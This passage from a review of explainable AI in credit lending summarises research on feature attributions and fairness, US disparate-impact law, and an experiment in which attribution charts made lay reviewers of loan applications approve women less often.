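Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had reported the main result in an earlier workshop paper, which found that knowing which features drive a disparity does not automatically lead to a fairer model. The evidence against removing features is limited, however, because so few companies proposed it. Removal sometimes helped the simple models, but in those models the researchers had replaced the missing features with new ones. It also improved the approval ratio of one company's own model. Attributions can also guide other changes,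 such as FairSHAP's edits to individual training values, which reduced gaps with little loss of accuracy.

Later work on lenders' own systems addresses related questions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audit loan-level data from a major US fintech platform. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) presents a method for detecting proxies and reducing their influence. Its author works at a US lending platform and developed the method because the lender needed a consistent, quantitative way to identify proxies. The author acknowledges that the paper takes a lender's view of fairness and does not directly represent applicants.

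### US law and official guidance

Blattner and colleagues describe how US fair-lending law stood in July 2023. It recognized two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. A claim of disparate impact had three steps:

1. The person bringing the claim showed that the practice caused a disproportionate harm.
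2. The lender showed that the practice met a legitimate business need.
3. The person bringing the claim could still win by showing that an alternative would reasonably meet the same need with less harm.

The Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but had not ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Federal regulations and lower courts had recognized them under both acts. This account is more than three years old and may not reflect current law.

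Feature attributions could help a lender decide what to examine at each step, but they could not settle a claim. On the third step, the evaluation found that a list of drivers was a poor guide to less discriminatory alternatives. The 1997 guidance on credit scoring from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, is relevant to the second step. According to Blattner and colleagues, regulators looked for an understandable relationship between a feature and an applicant's creditworthiness, as well as a statistical one. Attributions alone cannot establish such a relationship, as the earlier example of home ownership in two towns shows.

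US law also set no general standard for how transparent a model had to be, and it gave lenders little explicit guidance on how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, by the research organization FinRegLab, argues that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use of explanation tools.

### Do explanations help people notice bias?

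Many proposals for fairer automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature attributions help reviewers do this. They analysed responses from 350 members of the public in the United States, recruited through an online platform.

Participants saw loan applications with a model's prediction of whether each applicant would repay on time, then made their own prediction. The applications came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each one. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the university instead, which the model could use as a proxy for gender because several of the universities were women's colleges.

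Each participant judged two rounds of ten applications. In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's influence on the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, and each bar showed the feature's weight, multiplied by the feature's value if the feature was numeric. For a numeric feature centred on its average, this product equals the marginal Shapley value in log-odds.

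Between the rounds, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. The table shows the main effects, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant. Parity is the women's approval rate divided by the men's. For the model alone, parity was 0.67.

| Change | Feature shown | Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Parity |
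|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Explanations added | University | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, without explanations | University | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none | University | −0.46* | +0.03 |

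Explanations helped people notice bias only when the model used gender directly, but in both cases they made people's decisions less equal. Approval rates for women fell by 13 percentage points when participants saw gender and by 7 points when they saw universities, while rates for men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people justify the model's predictions instead of questioning them. Some participants who saw the charts described a women's college as a bad college. Even after learning about the bias, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

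People still made more equal decisions than the model alone in every condition, so the explanations weakened a correction people were already making. Disclosing the bias and the proxy largely reversed this effect. But participants who received explanations and both disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than those who received neither explanations nor disclosures.

The first two rows of the table provide the strongest evidence because they compare separate groups of people doing the same task. The next three rows compare the same people before and after a disclosure. Everyone received some information about bias between the rounds, so the study cannot separate the effect of that information from the effects of practice or survey questions about fairness.

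Explanations also made people slightly more accurate, but this result partly reflects how the researchers built the data. To imitate historical bias, they assigned genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time. Reviewers who followed the model's preference for men could therefore score as more accurate. A reviewer who believed the repayment records were correct might also disagree that equal approval rates are the right standard.

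Earlier experiments that Goyal and colleagues summarize had similar results. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) found that people rated a model as less fair when its explanations highlighted protected attributes. Those who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. In an experiment on bids for rental housing, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

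The participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were not loan officers, and they saw one applicant at a time. A professional auditor could instead see how much each feature contributes to the gap between men and women. This would show that university contributes to the gap even if the auditor did not know which colleges admit only women. The experiment did not test whether this kind of explanation improves people's decisions.
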